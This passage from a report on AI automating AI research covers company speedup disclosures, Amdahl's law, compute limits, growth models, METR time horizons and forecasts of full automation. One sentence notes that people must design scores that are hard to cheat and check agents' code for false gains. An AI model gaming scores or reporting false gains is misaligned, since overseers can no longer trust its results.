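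Companies also have reasons to understate automation. Chan and colleagues warn that they might do so for fear of government intervention. Companies' safety policies also contain thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's refers to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Its estimate that research was not yet going twice as fast therefore bears closely on whether it has crossed a threshold it would rather not cross. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for this as not reached.

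Anthropic's motives for publishing its figures on code are especially hard to judge. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in the same essay that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. A company would publish evidence that self-improving AI was coming if it sincerely feared the technology, but also if it wanted to impress investors.

The counts are probably accurate, since false figures would be risky in a securities filing and many employees could contradict them. The companies' interpretations deserve more caution, but they are more credible because the companies often qualify their own most impressive numbers. Anthropic volunteered that eightfold was too high, and OpenAI warned that research would probably not speed up as much as its metrics. Setting aside Kavukcuoglu's later remark, estimates for research as a whole range from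 no significant acceleration at Google DeepMind to less than a doubling at Anthropic. A real but moderate speedup fits both, as well as METR's finding that public records for long-running problems showed no clear acceleration by August 2026.

Outsiders could narrow this range without seeing a company's secrets. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire independent organisations to survey their researchers using the same method, and that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and publish only industry totals. A shared survey method would at least show whether Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in how much AI helps them or only in how they measure it.

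## From automated tasks to automated research

Agents write most of the code at leading AI companies, but research as a whole has sped up far less, partly because a project has to wait for its slow parts. Whether AI systems go on to automate research as a whole depends mostly on what happens to those parts.

### The ceiling set by the slow tasks

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, implies that if AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − s + s/k). If 60% of the work goes ten times as fast, the factor is about 2.2, and it can't exceed 2.5 however fast that 60% gets.

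| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speedup if that share goes 10 times as fast | Speedup if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating the first half of the work at most doubles the pace of research, but going from 90% to 99% automated can raise it tenfold. A modest speedup today is therefore weak evidence about how much full automation would speed up research.

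The essay *My picture of the present in AI* applies similar reasoning to AI companies, estimating that AI makes their engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the researchers' work, experiments also need compute, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data. In the formula, a 1.6-fold gain produces that overall speedup if it applies to roughly 35 to 45% of the work.

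### What researchers do with the time they save

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. When coding becomes cheap, they can switch to projects that need a lot of code, or test fifty variants instead of thinking hard about which three to try. Suppose they still spend 60% of their time on the accelerated tasks and get ten times as much done in it, and every 1% more of this work adds 0.6% to progress. The speedup is then

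k^s = 10^0.6 ≈ 4

instead of 2.2, and it has no ceiling. The truth probably lies somewhere between the two, because extra code can make up for some missing judgement but not for all of it.

The slow tasks may also speed up. At its July 2025 workshop, CSET found that experts often talked past one another because they had different scenarios in mind. In one, AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, each gain speeds up the next, and research eventually goes hundreds of times as fast. In another, automation grows the same way, but capabilities level off early because improvements become too hard to find. In a third, Amdahl's law limits the speedup because AI never learns to do a few of the tasks. In the last, called the "expanding pie", research speeds up, but people keep discovering that it needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

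There is already some evidence for the expanding pie. People who run research agents now spend much of their time designing scores that are hard to cheat and checking the agents' code for false gains, neither of which was a large part of the job in 2023. But these tasks could be automated too, so new tasks will keep people employed in research only if they appear faster than AI learns to do them.

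### Compute for experiments

An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments while the first is still training. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Erdil argued that automating research effort would be useful but would not produce enormous progress by itself, because companies also need chips and energy to test ideas. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought takes the possibility of very rapid progress seriously, but he called limited compute the strongest objection to it.

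They disagree about how far more thinking can replace experiments. A standard formula from economics helps to show what is at stake. If *L* is research labour, *C* is compute, and the two matter equally at the start, then

research output = (½ × L^e + ½ × C^e)^(1/e)

The exponent *e* sets how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays the same. Output only doubles if *e* is −1, but it rises tenfold if *e* is close to 0 and about thirtyfold if *e* is 0.5. So two people who agree about what AI systems can do may still expect very different rates of progress because they disagree about *e*.

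Seed noise is a reason to expect a low value. Detecting a gain of a given size takes a certain number of runs, however clever the researcher is, and some ideas fail only in large models, which take a lot of compute to train. But good judgement also saves compute. A researcher who compares two recipes on the same seeds may need far fewer runs, and in the TasteVal experiments Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts to reach the same scores. Davidson adds that AI might reduce the compute each experiment needs, since a more efficient training method also lets the same chips run more tests.

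These savings suggest that labour and compute can replace each other to some extent, but this doesn't show that they would continue with a hundred times as much labour. It is hard to tell how much labour and compute each contributed to past progress, because AI companies have increased their staff and their compute together.

To do research, AI systems would also need companies to give them chips. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, doubted that they would in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). Compute is so scarce, he wrote, that most of it goes to fairly certain gains for the next model. However, Google DeepMind has since put agents in charge of part of its compute.

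### Many copies of one researcher

Davidson estimates that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with an AI system as good as one of them could run thousands or even millions of copies, all equally capable. Hiring can't match this, since each new recruit tends to be less talented than the last.

The copies would also share the same blind spots. Suppose each copy gives an opinion on whether an idea will work, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Then *n* copies are worth only

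n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. If *ρ* is 0.2, ten copies are worth about 3.6 opinions and a thousand copies are worth about 5. Something similar happened in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, where most of the agents settled on a few similar ideas unless the researchers gave them different starting points.

This matters less when the copies do separate jobs. A thousand copies can debug a thousand programs, and an error in one doesn't affect the others. Copying should therefore help most with well-defined tasks and least with choosing research directions. Developers could get more variety by mixing models or training copies on different material. The copies also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

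### Whether progress can feed on itself

Economists have a simple model of how research builds on earlier research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, take it from the economist Charles Jones. If *A* is the level of software, measured for example by how much a given amount of compute can achieve, and *L* is research labour, then

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

Here *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. It is 1 if doubling their number doubles the pace, and lower if they duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips. *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out.

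When people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AI systems do it, better software lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones. If *L* therefore grows in step with *A*, we can replace *L* with *A*:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress then speeds up only if *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. Otherwise, each improvement helps find the next, but not enough to make up for the next one's greater difficulty.

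| λ | β | λ/β | Time for each doubling of A, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | The same |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer |

A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a sudden explosion. At a ratio of 1.2, if the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about seven and a half years instead of ten. A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out a dramatic change, because replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers could cause a large initial jump in speed that would then fade.

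Nobody knows the ratio with any precision. Cunningham and Shetty illustrate the history of AI with 10,000 person-years of research and a 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency. If *λ* is 1, the model implies that *A* grows roughly as total effort to the power 1/*β*, so the ratio is 1 with these round numbers. If the effort was really 100,000 person-years, the ratio is 0.8, and if it was 1,000, the ratio is 1.33. People can only guess at the total effort, and a tenfold error in either direction is enough to change the answer.

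The nanoGPT speedrun gives a very different result. METR found that the human effort behind each successful contribution had stayed roughly stable since January 2025, although METR had expected it to rise. Taken literally, this means that *β* is close to zero and the ratio is very large. But METR's figures for human effort are rough, and the contestants could borrow ideas that other people had spent years developing.

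Estimates based on history also tend to be too high for a world in which only labour increases. Researchers had more compute every year, and part of the progress attributed to their labour came from the extra experiments this allowed. With a fixed supply of chips, the same labour would probably have achieved less.

### How fast the algorithms improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers can reach the same capability with half the compute in less than five months, and with a sixth of the compute in a year.

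Progress has been much slower when measured on a single small model. METR cites two analyses of the nanoGPT speedrun, both of which found that the computation needed to reach the same loss has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 per year since GPT-2. One explanation is that the most important innovations help large models more than small ones, so a contest with a small model misses most of that benefit. The contest also misses any progress in post-training. The gap between 1.6 and 6 shows how much the estimate depends on what people count as the same capability.

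Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability gains in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute they took. People who overestimate a model's training compute will tend to underestimate how much its developers gained from better algorithms.

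If Kaplan is right, speeding up research matters more than it would if progress came mainly from larger training runs. But compute is still a limit, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Low apples and high apples

The growth model describes software with a single number, so a better setting and a new kind of optimiser count equally if they save the same amount of compute. Cunningham and Shetty think this hides an important difference between the two. Their model, in which agents can reach only the low apples, is the source of the apple-picking comparison that METR used to explain the RE-Bench results.

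Let *q* be the share of apples that an agent can reach. If *x_H* and *x_A* are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r_H* and *r_A* are the rates at which they find apples, then

share of apples left = q × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − q) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the improvements that both people and agents can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Suppose agents can reach 30% of the possible improvements and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money. With a budget that would let people find 10% of the improvements, agents find about 20%. With ten times that budget, people find 65% and agents reach their limit of 30%.

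A company should therefore spend on agents first, then switch to people once the agents' returns have fallen to the same level as people's. This produces a one-time jump, after which people continue to make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Amdahl's law and the growth model would instead give a lasting increase in speed. In practice, the jumps might blend into smoother progress, because companies release new models often, each model can get a little further than the last, and people's discoveries make new improvements possible for agents.

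The nanoGPT speedrun has improved through both original research and shallow changes. Muon came from original research into optimisers and cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. One shallow change lowered a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15. Among the records that credit AI agents, one saved only about 1.2% by replacing slow loops with library calls, and another saved only about 0.9% by merging two operations on the chip.

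But shallow changes add up. METR classified the records by depth and found that shallow and moderate ones together made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ideas. An agent limited to easier changes could still have achieved much of the speedup. Some of those changes, though, were easy only because someone else had already done the hard part. One record gained 30% by adopting a newly released, sophisticated library for computing attention. Deep ideas can also be worth more elsewhere, as Muon was when developers adopted it for far larger models.

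It is hard to say how much agents can accomplish. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that an agent's improvements are worth about a week of professional work, and in another around a month, both based on a loose reading of the evidence from early 2026. The expenditure horizons of the two best agents in METR's later speedrun test correspond to only two or three days of work. Running the same agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because it finds mostly the same improvements.

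Claude Fable 5's speedrun fits the model less well, since the agent was still finding improvements after more than a week. Perhaps it had not yet run out of easy improvements, or perhaps patient testing lets an agent find some of the harder ones. The model's fixed limit on what an agent can find is a simplification, and Cunningham and Shetty also leave out people who use agents as assistants, which is how most AI research now works.

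An extension of the model covers agents that improve their own successors. Progress sustains itself without people if each doubling of the agents' ability leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. The growth model has a similar condition, but here the condition can hold for a while and then fail if the agents reach a part of the tree with few apples.

### METR's time horizons

The most widely used measure for forecasting automation is METR's time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then has each agent try every task six times and fits a curve, which one can write as

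chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. If *b* were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes.

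The horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 165 days on an older set of tasks. If it kept doubling every 131 days from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a month of full-time work in mid-2027 and a year of work in late 2028. If it doubled every 165 days instead, it would reach those lengths in late 2027 and mid-2029.

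There are several reasons not to trust these dates. One is that the horizons themselves are uncertain, especially the recent ones. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis, and a shift by a factor of 2.3 moves the extrapolated dates by only about five months.

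It matters more whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and o1. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off, or rises steeply, at some point among tasks that take months.

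The biggest problem is that the tasks differ from research. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and most can be scored automatically. METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, like a freelancer in the first few hours, and warns that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. A year of research consists largely of finding a clear goal, which a year-long task of this kind would already have.

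METR updated the measure in November 2026, when it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the trend continues where a computer can check the answer, but it would be risky to assume that it extends to research judgement.

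### An estimate from inside Anthropic

Another way to forecast is to check whether AI progress as a whole has already sped up. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR used an internal index that combines many test scores. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

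METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though the public version omits the evidence for this. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

This is the best outside estimate so far, but the 80% is a subjective guess, and most of the tests in the index have clear goals and checkable answers. A similar acceleration has also happened without automated research. Epoch AI found that growth in its own capabilities index rose by about 90% in April 2024, when agents could do very little research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length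 before answering. A new training method could also be behind part of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Forecasts of full automation

The METR report led one group of forecasters to predict faster progress within days of its release. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

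In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo also moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and he lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one year. By August, the group considered time horizons a weak basis for such forecasts. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers, which is more directly relevant but much harder to measure.

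The group reasonably revises its dates in both directions as new evidence arrives, but a single guess about causes moved this forecast by a year or more. If AI accounts for much less than 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, or if the index exaggerates progress on open-ended work, the group loses its main reason for the new date.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reasons mainly from public benchmarks. He gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and 30% for 2027. His central argument is that AI advances mostly through the unglamorous work of scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas like the transformer are rare. If so, AI systems that are good at engineering could advance the field without much creativity, though more slowly.

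His evidence includes a test in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, and Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. This is impressive engineering, but the starting program evidently left much room for improvement, and the models had a fixed score to aim for.

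Clark's estimate for 2027 was no higher because he thought research needs some unconventional insight, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. He wrote this in the first half of 2026, and AI has advanced quickly in mathematics since, so he might now give that reason less weight. He also said that if full automation has not happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the present approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

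OpenAI's March 2028 date for its automated researcher is a goal, not a probability estimate. That system would work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach its goal well before Clark's milestone. In October 2026, FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report by the end of 2027 that a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. These forecasts concern different events, so they contradict each other less than their dates suggest.

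Lambert disagreed more fundamentally, arguing in 2025 that AI would make a lot of progress without an obvious acceleration. In his view, machine learning research depends on examining data, building intuitions and sometimes committing to a large training run on a hunch, while AI systems were moving towards rapid trial and error to improve narrow scores. He also expected each improvement to matter less as AI systems became more complicated. A reader who thinks very rapid progress is likely replied that an AI as good as the best researchers would, by definition, also be able to do the messy parts. That is true, but it doesn't establish how long such an AI would take to build. The reader cited a forecast that getting from fully automated engineering to fully automated research would take about five years of unaided human work. If automated engineering made progress five times as fast, as the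 same forecast assumed, this would take a year. At three times, which the reader thought more realistic, it would take about 20 months.

If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, it counts against Lambert's prediction, though Google DeepMind's steady index supports the prediction. Lambert's description of research has held up better, since agents given open questions still do badly at much the same things he listed.

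Paleka also expected gradual change, but for another reason. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every serious AI company is already trying as hard as it can to automate its own research. That should leave few easy gains, so automation should advance steadily. Other jobs may change more abruptly once companies turn to them. Paleka also thinks time horizons are the wrong guide to how fast research will go, because people and AI working together can speed it up long before AI can work alone. This view fits events since 2025 quite well, and it means research could become considerably faster while a full AI researcher was still years away.

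CSET's participants doubted that new data would settle such disagreements in advance, because each side can explain away unwelcome evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress concluded that the models lacked general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress saw a software problem that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum, while the other side concludes that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check.

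CSET suggested watching how quickly AI acquires a sequence of research skills: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. The time AI takes to get from engineering to running experiments might give some idea of when it will be able to set strategy. But CSET knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills, and it warned that there may be little sign of progress on them until shortly before full automation.
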